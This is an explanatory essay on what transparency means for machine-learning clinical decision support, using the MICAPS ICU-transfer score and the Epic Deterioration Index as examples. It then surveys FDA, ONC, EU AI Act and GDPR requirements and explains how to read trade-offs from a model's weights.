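# Transparency Requirements for AI Decision Tools, and Why Opaque Weighted Models Can Fail Them: The Case of Clinical Decision Support

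## What transparency asks of a clinical decision tool

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Many of these tools are now built with machine learning, in which a program uses thousands of past cases to derive a formula that turns a new patient's facts into a score. Hospitals use these tools to spot patients who are getting worse, read scans and adjust doses. Regulators and ethicists ask that the tools be transparent, but they do not all mean the same thing by "transparent", and a tool can meet one definition while failing another.

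### From a patient's facts to a recommendation

An emergency department has just admitted a hypothetical 58-year-old man to a general medical ward. He is breathing fast, at 28 breaths a minute, but his oxygen level and blood pressure are normal and he is fully awake. He has diabetes and high blood pressure. His blood tests show a raised white cell count, normal kidney function and a lactate of 2.4 mmol/L, which is somewhat high and can mean his tissues are short of oxygen. His doctor has to decide whether to leave him on the ward or ask the intensive care team to assess him.

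Zahid, Ata and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting ICU transfer for high-risk patients upon medical admission*, built a score for this moment called MICAPS. The man gets 10 points for being 60 or younger, 9 for the lactate, 6 for having one or two chronic conditions, 5 for being male, 4 for the breathing rate and 3 for the white cells, for a total of 37. He would have received 25 more if he had been deeply unconscious, which means below 9 on the 15-point Glasgow Coma Scale. His age, lactate and so on are the model's inputs, and the points are its weights. A weight is a number in a model that sets how strongly one quantity raises or lowers another.

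This man's total of 37 leads to a recommendation only if it reaches the threshold somebody has chosen for the software. With a threshold of 35, MICAPS flagged 78.0% of the patients who later went to intensive care and correctly did not flag 70.1% of those who did not. With a threshold of 40, the figures were 67.4% and 81.3%. A hospital that uses 35 would therefore get a prompt to consider intensive care for this man, and a hospital that uses 40 would not, even though the weights are identical. Among the patients in the study, the higher threshold would mean about 1,200 fewer needless alarms and about 100 more missed patients. Zahid and colleagues looked for the best threshold with Youden's index (the two percentages added together, minus 100), which gives a point lost on either percentage equal weight. The two thresholds nearly tie on that index, at 48.1 for 35 and 48.7 for 40. Whether a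 missed deterioration is no worse than a needless alarm is a value judgement that patient data cannot settle.

The weights themselves came from 11,847 admissions to Hamad General Hospital in Qatar during 2019. Each case carried a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. Here the label was whether staff later transferred the patient to medical intensive care, as they did with 909. The team used logistic regression, which writes the log-odds of transfer as a sum,

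log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of transfer and each *x* records one fact about the patient. The procedure searches for the values of *b* that make the recorded labels most probable. To get points that a doctor can add up, the team divided each *b* by the smallest one and rounded. A lactate above 1.7 multiplied the odds of transfer by 1.96, with the other inputs unchanged, and became 9 points. A coma score below 9 multiplied them by 6.54 and became 25.

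The label matters more than the algebra because it records what clinicians in Qatar did, which is not quite the same as what their patients needed. Zahid and colleagues suggest that younger patients may get more points because clinicians saw them as "more salvageable", though this is only one possible explanation. If so, the ten points for age reproduce a judgement about who is worth a bed. The same man at 61 would score 27, well under either threshold. The study's data also do not show which patients were referred to intensive care but not admitted. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* describes a broader label, death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, as a common choice for other early warning scores. That label still combines a patient outcome with a staff decision.

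MICAPS has yet to undergo a prospective trial at several hospitals, but hundreds of hospitals already use the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the American health-records company Epic Systems. It involves more steps between inputs and action than MICAPS does. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 from 31 clinical measures. At 65, a threshold Stanford chose after testing the model on its own patients, an alert goes to the patient's nurse and physician, who meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. The protocol requires no particular treatment. Other researchers have tested the index with thresholds of 41, 54, 60 and 69, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally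 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In one of those studies, raising the threshold from 41 to 54 cut the share of deteriorating patients caught from 50% to 24%. Explaining why an alert did or did not come therefore requires knowing the threshold as well as the weights.

### Four things that go by the name of transparency

Much of what regulators ask for is disclosure, meaning information about the tool as a whole, such as its purpose, inputs, training data, validation and limits. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the US FDA issued in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts, is mostly about disclosure. Before buying a tool, a hospital needs this information to check whether the developers tested it on patients like its own. About 70% of the MICAPS patients were 60 or younger, so a geriatric hospital has reason to question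 whether the tool suits its patients. Regulators need disclosure to judge risks and notice when performance declines, and clinicians need it to know when not to use the tool. Small errors in disclosure can do harm. A footnote to the MICAPS table of points lists patients aged 60 or under as the reference group, which should get no points for age, but the table gives them ten. A programmer who followed the footnote could give the points to the wrong patients.

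A fuller form of transparency shows the model's workings, meaning the weights or rule it applies to every patient. Auditors, regulators and hospital technical staff need this information to look for faults before anyone is harmed, and a clinician who has it can predict how the score will change when a test result changes. The FDA principles include this "logic" in transparency, but makers are expected to share it only when it is available and easy to understand, so they can follow the principles without disclosing the weights.

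An explanation is an account of why the tool gave this output for this patient. For the man on the ward, it is the list of points that add up to 37. His doctor needs it to check the result. If the lactate reading came from a spoiled sample, he loses nine points and drops to 28, below both thresholds. The patient or his family may need it to contest the result. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can challenge a rule or an input that nobody recorded. Even with a record, the person affected has to find the error, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks four grounds for challenging a decision by strength and finds that explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the weakest two. They can expose a local inaccuracy in the model or a mistake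 about a similar case, but they cannot establish that the model misjudged what this patient's own facts warranted.

A justification gives reasons why the recommended course is the right one. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish describing how a decision came about from giving reasons that make it acceptable. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had already noted that a justification need not describe the actual decision process. In the man's case, the justification might be that he is likely to need help with his breathing soon, he has a good chance of recovering if he gets it, he wants the treatment, and nobody with a stronger claim is waiting for the bed. None of the inputs to MICAPS corresponds to the last two reasons.

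He needs reasons of this kind to consent to the transfer or refuse it, and his clinicians need them to account for what they did. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, say that staff owe such an account to patients and their families, colleagues, and whoever oversees the staff's work. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that contesting a decision also requires access to its rationale, and that access to the system alone is not enough.

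A tool's accuracy does not by itself justify acting on its output. MICAPS has an area under the curve of 0.809, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who went to intensive care has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 81% of the time. This is a reason to believe that patients like this man tend to get transferred, but a much weaker reason to transfer him, because the label records only whether patients were transferred. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes epistemic justification, which rests on how reliable the output is, from moral justification, which concerns fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected.

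MICAPS, then, offers disclosure, open workings and a complete explanation of every score, but no justification for treating a man of 58 differently from a man of 61. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a simple, open and otherwise fair rule for allocating donor organs lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept this rule, even though everybody can read it. The paper also gives the reverse example of paracetamol, which people trust with good reason because of its record of testing and the institutions behind it, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

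### Why a model may be impossible to follow

A model is opaque if a competent user cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill among the people examining the model, and the complexity of machine-learning models. The distinction matters in practice because each source has a different remedy.

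The problem with the Epic index is secrecy. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reported in 2021 that its structure, parameters and training procedure were not public, whereas anyone could look up the basis of NEWS, the early warning score of Britain's Royal College of Physicians. Gallo and colleagues have since described the index as an ordinal logistic regression, which is closely related to the method behind MICAPS. A model of that kind with 31 inputs might be quite easy to follow if Epic published the weights.

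A tool can be opaque because its users lack the skill to read it. A ward nurse who can't interpret a column of regression coefficients may still understand a card of whole-number points, so training or a well-made card solves much of this problem.

Complexity is harder to fix. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* names the score's method and all 97 of its inputs. But the method is gradient boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. Even a statistician with the entire model could not trace by hand how one patient's breathing rate changed the total.

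Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished two ways of responding to complexity. One is to use a readable model ("interpretable" in the literature), in which a person can trace each factor's effect on the output. The other is to leave the model as it is and use a separate procedure to produce a post-hoc explanation, after the output has appeared.

Lipton divides the first option into three tests: whether a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each input and weight has a plain meaning, and whether the training procedure is known to settle on a single answer. A model can pass one and fail the others. For example, a linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can hold the whole model in mind, so Lipton denies that linear models are inherently readable.

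He also warns that a weight can look more meaningful than it is, because it depends on which other inputs are in the model. His example is flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. MICAPS shows the same thing with real patients. Taken alone, being 60 or younger made almost no difference to the odds of transfer (an odds ratio of 1.06). When the regression also included consciousness, breathing, chronic illness and the other inputs, the ratio rose to 2.15. The ten points come from this adjusted ratio.

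Post-hoc explanations have a different weakness, which is that they can be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the output. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the actions and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, described the strategy in words. The second model's explanations could sound right without matching what the first model had done.

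### The question to put to a tool

Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness and contestability better than open workings do. Savulescu co-wrote both papers, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent papers would. Both are right that open workings do not make a rule acceptable. But the red sports car is an awkward example for them, because people can object to that rule only when they can read it. Checks on outcomes are good at finding faults that an auditor already suspects, but they would reveal this rule in an opaque model only if somebody compared the outcomes of patients who drive red sports cars with everyone else's, and it is hard to see why anybody would.

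The person who must answer for a clinical decision should be able to find out how the tool weighed one consideration against another. MICAPS assigns ten points for age and nine for a raised lactate, so a doctor can see that age counts slightly more and say whether she agrees. To do the same with the Epic index, she would need weights that its maker had not published as of 2021. With eCARTv5, she would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation.

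A hospital can start with the law, which sets the minimum a maker must disclose. If the weights are open, staff can then read the trade-offs directly. If not, they depend on explanations, and have to test whether these are faithful to the model and then, separately, whether they help clinicians make better decisions. Where explanations are inadequate, strong validation may be enough for a prediction, such as this man's risk of getting worse. It is a much less convincing substitute when the software recommends what would be ethically right for him, because a family that asks why is asking for moral reasons.

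## Which legal requirements apply, and what each demands

Several laws set transparency requirements for clinical decision support. In the United States, a tool may fall under medical-device law, the certification rules for electronic health records, both, or neither. In the European Union, the AI Act overlaps with data-protection law. A hospital can usually work out which requirements apply from a few facts about the tool, most of which should be in the maker's sales material.

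### Finding the rules for a tool

The legal requirements depend first on where the software is sold, and then mainly on who uses it. American law exempts some decision support software from device regulation, but only if it serves health care professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device.

Which requirements apply also depends on what data the software reads. A tool that analyses a scan or a heart trace falls under American device law no matter how much its maker discloses, while a tool that reads a typed laboratory result may not. Urgency also matters, because regulators treat advice that a doctor can consider for a week differently from an alarm she must answer in minutes.

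In the United States, the legal requirements can also depend on whether the tool came bundled with the hospital's certified health-record system. In Europe, they can depend on whether a clinician really makes the decision or merely passes on the score.

How easily a person can follow the model is not on this list, and the omission leads to some odd results.

### The four FDA criteria

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads that exemption. The current version, of 29 January 2026, replaced one of 6 January and differs from it by a minor correction on two pages. The guidance does not bind anyone, but the statute does, and software must meet all four of its criteria to escape device regulation:

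1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a particular patient.

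The criteria on data depend on fine distinctions. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A radiologist's written finding is information, but the scan behind it is an image. Even five successive gaps between heartbeats, taken from a portable monitor, count as a pattern. In another FDA example, software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements and alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating fails all four criteria. The Epic index, which recalculates every 15 minutes, looks much like that software, although the guidance does not name commercial products.

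A ranked list of treatments meets the criterion on recommendations, but a specific directive does not. As an exception, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest one approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The exception can also cover a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

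A tool that fails a criterion is a device. It can still be sold lawfully, but its maker may first need FDA clearance or approval. The fourth criterion is therefore a condition for an exemption and doesn't create a general duty of openness. A company that prefers to keep its model opaque can have it regulated as a device, in which case FDA judges its safety and effectiveness.

### What a clinician must be able to review

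FDA recommends that makers seeking to meet the fourth criterion state the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should identify every required input and explain how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. This description should cover the general method, the data used, and the results of clinical validation, including any groups for whom performance is poor or unknown. The data should be described in enough detail for clinicians to see whether their patients resemble those in it.

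The earlier recommendations concern disclosure, while the last comes closer to explanation. Each output should include the relevant facts about the patient and note anything missing, corrupted or unexpected. The agency adds that a clinician will understand an output better if she can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of the agency's approved examples, the software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline.

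That example works because the guideline has written criteria to match. A model with learned weights has no such criteria, and the most informative example for these models is one that FDA rejects. The software reads a patient's record, including the findings of her latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the labelling gives the purpose, users, patient population and outputs. The tool still fails for three reasons. The clinician cannot tell which information it considers. The clinician also lacks details of the training and validation data, such as the spread of breast density and ethnicity, and so cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Finally, the clinician has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

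The complaint about key variables comes closest to requiring an explanation of a learned model's output, but it still falls some way short of requiring the weights. If the maker responded by displaying "breast density, age, family history" beside each recommendation, the clinician would know which variables mattered, but not how many years of age the model treats as offsetting a given difference in density. FDA says a maker's summary "could include" the logic or methods relied upon, so the maker can choose whether to include them.

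Secrecy and complexity do not disqualify a tool either. FDA recommends adequate plain-language background even when the software is proprietary or complex. A company cannot cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold that background, but it can provide it without disclosing its formula. Even a model as complex as eCARTv5 could in principle qualify if its makers redesigned it for decisions that are not urgent. FDA also warns against giving clinicians too much detail and suggests that some developers may need usability tests to check whether users understand the information.

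Knowing a learned model's inputs, training data and key variables may not amount to reviewing "the basis" of its recommendation, because the basis for ranking one treatment above another is the weighting. A clinician with that information can decide how far to trust the tool in general, and can form her own opinion of the patient, but she cannot see how the model got from those facts to this ranking. Still, the statute is meant to keep her from relying primarily on the software, and knowing its limits may be enough for that. The agency's reading is therefore defensible as a guard against blind reliance, but it gives little assurance that anyone has examined the trade-offs.

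The agency is stricter about recommendations drawn from published research than about software trained on patient records, for which a description of the data can suffice. In another of its examples, a tool that ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies fails partly because the user cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

### Why urgent tools fail

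FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency is concerned about automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. This bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no prompt came (an error of omission). FDA holds that urgency makes both kinds of error worse, because a hurried user cannot adequately consider other information.

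Being easy to check does not exempt a tool from device regulation when the decision it supports is urgent. MICAPS fits on a card, and a doctor can check a patient's total in less than a minute, but it is used to decide whether to call the intensive care team now. The nearest example in the guidance is software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care, which FDA treats as a device. FDA would probably treat a software version of MICAPS the same way. By contrast, a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can stay outside device regulation, even if its arithmetic is far harder to follow.

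The rule makes more sense if reviewing the basis includes asking whether data from one hospital in Qatar apply to this patient, because nobody will do that at the bedside while the patient struggles to breathe. If the review only means checking a sum, the rule looks perverse. Either way, it gives the maker of an urgent tool no legal advantage for choosing a readable model.

### Disclosure through the health record

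Other US requirements applied to clinical tools through the certification of electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these systems, and hospitals need certified ones to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Under the HTI-1 rule, which took effect on 8 February 2024, ONC used certification to make developers disclose more about predictive software (ONC, 2024).

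According to Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024), the rule covered any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis in support of a decision. This included simple equations as well as machine learning. The law firm gives sepsis prediction as an example, and expects the rule to cover large language models too when health record developers supply them for decision support.

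For each such tool, the developer had to provide "source attributes", which ONC likened to a model card, a standard summary sheet for an AI model. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these attributes, which include the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses demographic or social information. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version from within the record system by the end of 2024. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors to demand access to it from their managers and software suppliers.

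The duty fell on the developer of the certified record. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, it covered tools that other companies had built if the developer supplied them as part of the certified product. A hospital that programmed MICAPS itself would have had no such sheet to consult. HTI-1 required only disclosure, and the attributes it listed did not include weights or reasons for an individual output.

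ONC has now withdrawn the model card requirement. Its HTI-5 final rule was published in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists the duties the rule removes: supporting source attributes, letting users see and modify them, and, separately, managing the risks of predictive tools. After public comment, ONC retreated from much of its original plan, removing 14 certification criteria rather than the 34 it had proposed, but it still removed the model card requirement.

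When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, it relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, as National Law Review recounts. It also argued that fewer requirements would free developers to serve their customers and make it easier for competitors to enter the market, in a Federal Register passage quoted in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) had estimated that the original proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of work in the first year. That figure covers the whole proposal, so it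 doesn't show how much of the saving relates to model cards.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospital and clinician commenters objected that without a standard disclosure they would have to vet AI tools themselves, as reported in Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Lower prices are unlikely to offset this extra work, since ONC assumes in its impact analysis that developers will put their savings into innovation and not directly into price cuts.

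Developers reported that clinicians seldom open model cards, but this is weaker evidence that the cards go unused than it seems. A purchasing committee might read a card closely once, before the tool goes live, and ward staff might never open it. Traffic from clinicians would then be low even if the card had informed the purchase. The developers who reported the low traffic also bore the cost of the requirement. Still, ONC's critics would have a stronger case if they could point to hospitals that had rejected or restricted a tool because of what its card revealed.

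ONC has left open returning to AI oversight in a later rule. Until it does, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in the purchase contract, and the old list of source attributes is a reasonable starting point. Device law and nondiscrimination law still apply where they did before.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main transparency duties to "high-risk" systems. Clinical software can qualify as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, as European device law requires for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It can also qualify if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services.

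Article 13 applies to high-risk systems of both kinds. Makers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. They must also describe its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could plausibly comply by disclosing thoroughly and giving a modest account of how far its model's output can be explained.

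Article 14 covers human oversight and applies to the same systems. Staff who supervise the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it, and the Act specifically mentions keeping them aware of automation bias. FDA treats that bias as a reason to regulate a tool for urgent decisions as a device, while the Act requires design and oversight measures against it.

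Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives the patient a right. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whom an emergency department ranked using triage software could invoke it, but a patient on a ward with a sepsis alarm generally could not, because being high-risk is not enough to bring a medical device under Article 86.

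The duties in Articles 13 and 14 are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a hospital with an emergency triage tool should not assume that the postponement covers that article. Makers of medical devices also have to check which part of the Act applies to them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a section where most of these articles would no longer apply to them directly and device law would set the requirements instead.

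### The right to an explanation under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its right to an explanation is the strongest among the rules here. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone who has been subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract.

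An operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. This information did not explain the refusal and seemed to contradict it.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should give the customer her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check all this, the expert thought it should also supply a list of scores the same formula had produced over the surrounding year. The CJEU disagreed about what makes information meaningful. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not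 enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. Even if its system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

Disclosing the weights is therefore not enough under the GDPR, and may not be necessary. The regression equation behind MICAPS would probably not be an adequate explanation for the man on the ward, but his list of points, with a sentence or two of context, might be. An unfaithful post-hoc explanation of an opaque model would not describe the procedure the company "actually applied", even if it were easy to read.

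The CJEU came closest to addressing trade-offs when it said the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell the customer how much a change in their data would have changed the result. If the man's doctors told him that a normal lactate would have cut his score from 37 to 28, and that being three years older would have cut it to 27, he could work out that the two facts are nearly interchangeable in the score. But he would need both statements, and the judgment does not say that anyone must provide more than one.

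A company that invokes trade secrets to limit the right must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The right, as the judgment interprets it, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It usually won't apply to a patient whose doctor considers a score but makes her own decision. But in an earlier case, SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A patient could argue by analogy that a score which staff almost always follow is the real decision.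 If that argument succeeded, explaining the score would not be enough, because the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must show | Must they show trade-offs? |
|---|---|---|---|
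| US device exemption, fourth criterion (as FDA reads it) | Makers who want to stay outside device law | Purpose, inputs, method, data and validation; relevant patient facts, missing data and key variables | No |
| HTI-1 source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Developers who supply a predictive tool with a certified health record | Output, intended and out-of-scope uses, training and test data | No |
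| HTI-5, from 28 December 2026 | The same developers | No source attributes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems | Purpose, accuracy, limits, risks; help with interpreting the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems, and the organisations using them | Enough for staff to oversee and override the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using a system for a listed purpose | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
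| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisations responsible for a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | Not expressly, though the effect of changing a fact may be part of the answer |

A hypothetical tool helps psychiatrists choose an antidepressant for outpatients. It uses diagnoses, ages, past treatments and current medicines from the record to rank the options by a learned score that combines expected improvement with side effects. In the United States, its status depends on the fourth criterion, because its data are ordinary medical information, its output is a list, and the psychiatrist has days to decide. If the maker discloses the inputs, the data and the validation results, and names the key variables for each patient, the tool can probably stay outside device law and be sold without prior FDA review. Even with all of that information,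 the psychiatrist might not know how much expected improvement is given up in the score to avoid weight gain. In Europe, the tool would probably be a high-risk medical device, subject to Articles 13 and 14 from August 2028 if they still bind devices directly by then. Article 86 would not apply, and the GDPR right would arise only if the psychiatrist had in effect left the choice to the software.

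An alarm that reads the same kind of record and warns ward staff of possible sepsis closely matches one of FDA's own examples. FDA treats such software as a device because it supports a time-critical decision, and publishing every weight would not change that. European law would probably treat the alarm much like the antidepressant tool, but Article 86 could also apply if the hospital used it to triage emergency patients. Patients would have difficulty claiming an explanation under the GDPR, because a nurse or doctor normally examines them before treatment.

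An American hospital buying the alarm should ask what FDA has cleared it to do and on what evidence. FDA may not have reviewed the antidepressant tool, and the hospital will have to negotiate for its weights because none of these rules requires the maker to give them to a customer.

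## Reading a model's trade-offs from its weights

A hospital that has a model's weights can work out how large a change in one factor offsets a given change in another. In a simple model, this takes a single division. Suppose a logistic regression that predicts deterioration has a weight of 0.05 for each year of age and 0.40 for each mmol/L of lactate. One extra mmol/L of lactate adds as much to the log-odds as eight extra years of age, because 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. A 50-year-old with a lactate of 3 mmol/L therefore gets the same score as a 58-year-old with a lactate of 2 mmol/L if they are otherwise alike.

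The general definition uses slopes. The slope for a factor is the rate at which the output changes as that factor rises and everything else stays the same. The trade-off between two factors is the ratio of their slopes:

trade-off = (∂*f* / ∂*x*₁) / (∂*f* / ∂*x*₂)

where *f* is the output and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the factors. In a logistic regression, the slopes of the log-odds are simply the weights. It makes no difference if the software displays a probability *p* instead, because each slope is then the weight times *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels in the division.

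For a score with cut-offs, readers have to compare the sizes of the jumps instead of the slopes. In MICAPS, lactate changes the score only when it crosses 1.7 mmol/L, so a lactate of 1.8 counts the same as a lactate of 9.

Uncertainty in the weights also makes the ratio uncertain. If the data are compatible with an age weight from 0.03 to 0.07, one mmol/L of lactate offsets between about 6 and 13 years of age.

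### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The size of a weight depends on the units of its input, so a list of weights does not reliably rank what matters most. If a programmer records age in decades instead of years, its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and exceeds the 0.40 weight for lactate, although every patient gets the same score as before. The trade-off also stays the same, since one unit of lactate still adds as much to the score as 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.8 of a decade, or eight years of age.

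Analysts sometimes put weights on a common scale by quoting each one per standard deviation, a measure of how widely a factor varies among patients. The weights then depend on the patient population. Suppose two hospitals use the same model. In a general hospital where age has a standard deviation of 18 years and lactate one of 1.5 mmol/L, the standardised weights are 0.90 for age and 0.60 for lactate, so age looks more important. In a geriatric hospital where the standard deviation of age is only 6 years, they are 0.30 and 0.60, so lactate looks more important.

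Many models also take the logarithm of a laboratory value, so that a few very high readings do not dominate. The trade-off then depends on the patient's reading. If the natural logarithm of lactate had a weight of 1.2, the slope would be 1.2 divided by the lactate level. An extra mmol/L would count as much as about 12 extra years of age for a patient whose lactate was 2, and about 4 years for one whose lactate was 6.

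A harder problem arises when two inputs always agree in the training data. Suppose a hospital's software orders blood cultures whenever a doctor ticks "sepsis suspected", and every past patient has both or neither. Weights on the tick and the cultures of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all add 2 to the score of a patient with both and nothing to the score of a patient with neither. The three models therefore make identical predictions, and no amount of data from this hospital can distinguish them. At another hospital, where doctors order cultures by hand, a patient might have the tick but no cultures, and the models would add 1, 2 and 5 respectively.

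A technical setting often determines the weights. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, splits the effect evenly and gives 1 and 1. The lasso penalises their absolute values, so 1 and 1 incur the same penalty as 2 and 0. Neither method would give 5 and −3, but an unpenalised regression can easily produce similar weights when two inputs *almost* always agree. A reader might then take the −3 as evidence that blood cultures protect patients.

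Factors can also interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Take an invented score for whether to go ahead with a treatment:

score = 0.6*b* − 0.2*r* − 0.5*br*

where *b* is the expected benefit and *r* is the strength of the patient's refusal, both from 0 to 1. At a glance, benefit seems to count three times as much as refusal. But the slope for benefit is 0.6 − 0.5*r*, which falls as the refusal gets stronger.

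| Strength of refusal | Slope for benefit | Benefit at which the score is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.10 | None within the range |

If the software recommends treatment whenever the score is above zero, a refusal stronger than about 0.86 prevents a recommendation, however large the benefit. Nobody could find this veto by comparing 0.6 with 0.2.

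The separate weights in such a formula also depend on how the programmer codes the inputs. If the software records agreement, *a* = 1 − *r*, instead of refusal, the same score becomes 0.1*b* + 0.2*a* + 0.5*ab* − 0.2. The weight on benefit drops from 0.6 to 0.1, but every recommendation stays the same. The 0.6 is the slope of the score with respect to benefit for a patient who does not object at all, and the 0.1 is the slope for one who objects as strongly as possible. Anyone inspecting an ethics adviser with learned weights, such as METHAD, therefore needs to check how its inputs are coded. Methods that give each factor a single share of the output, such as Shapley values, have to divide the joint term between the two factors by some convention.

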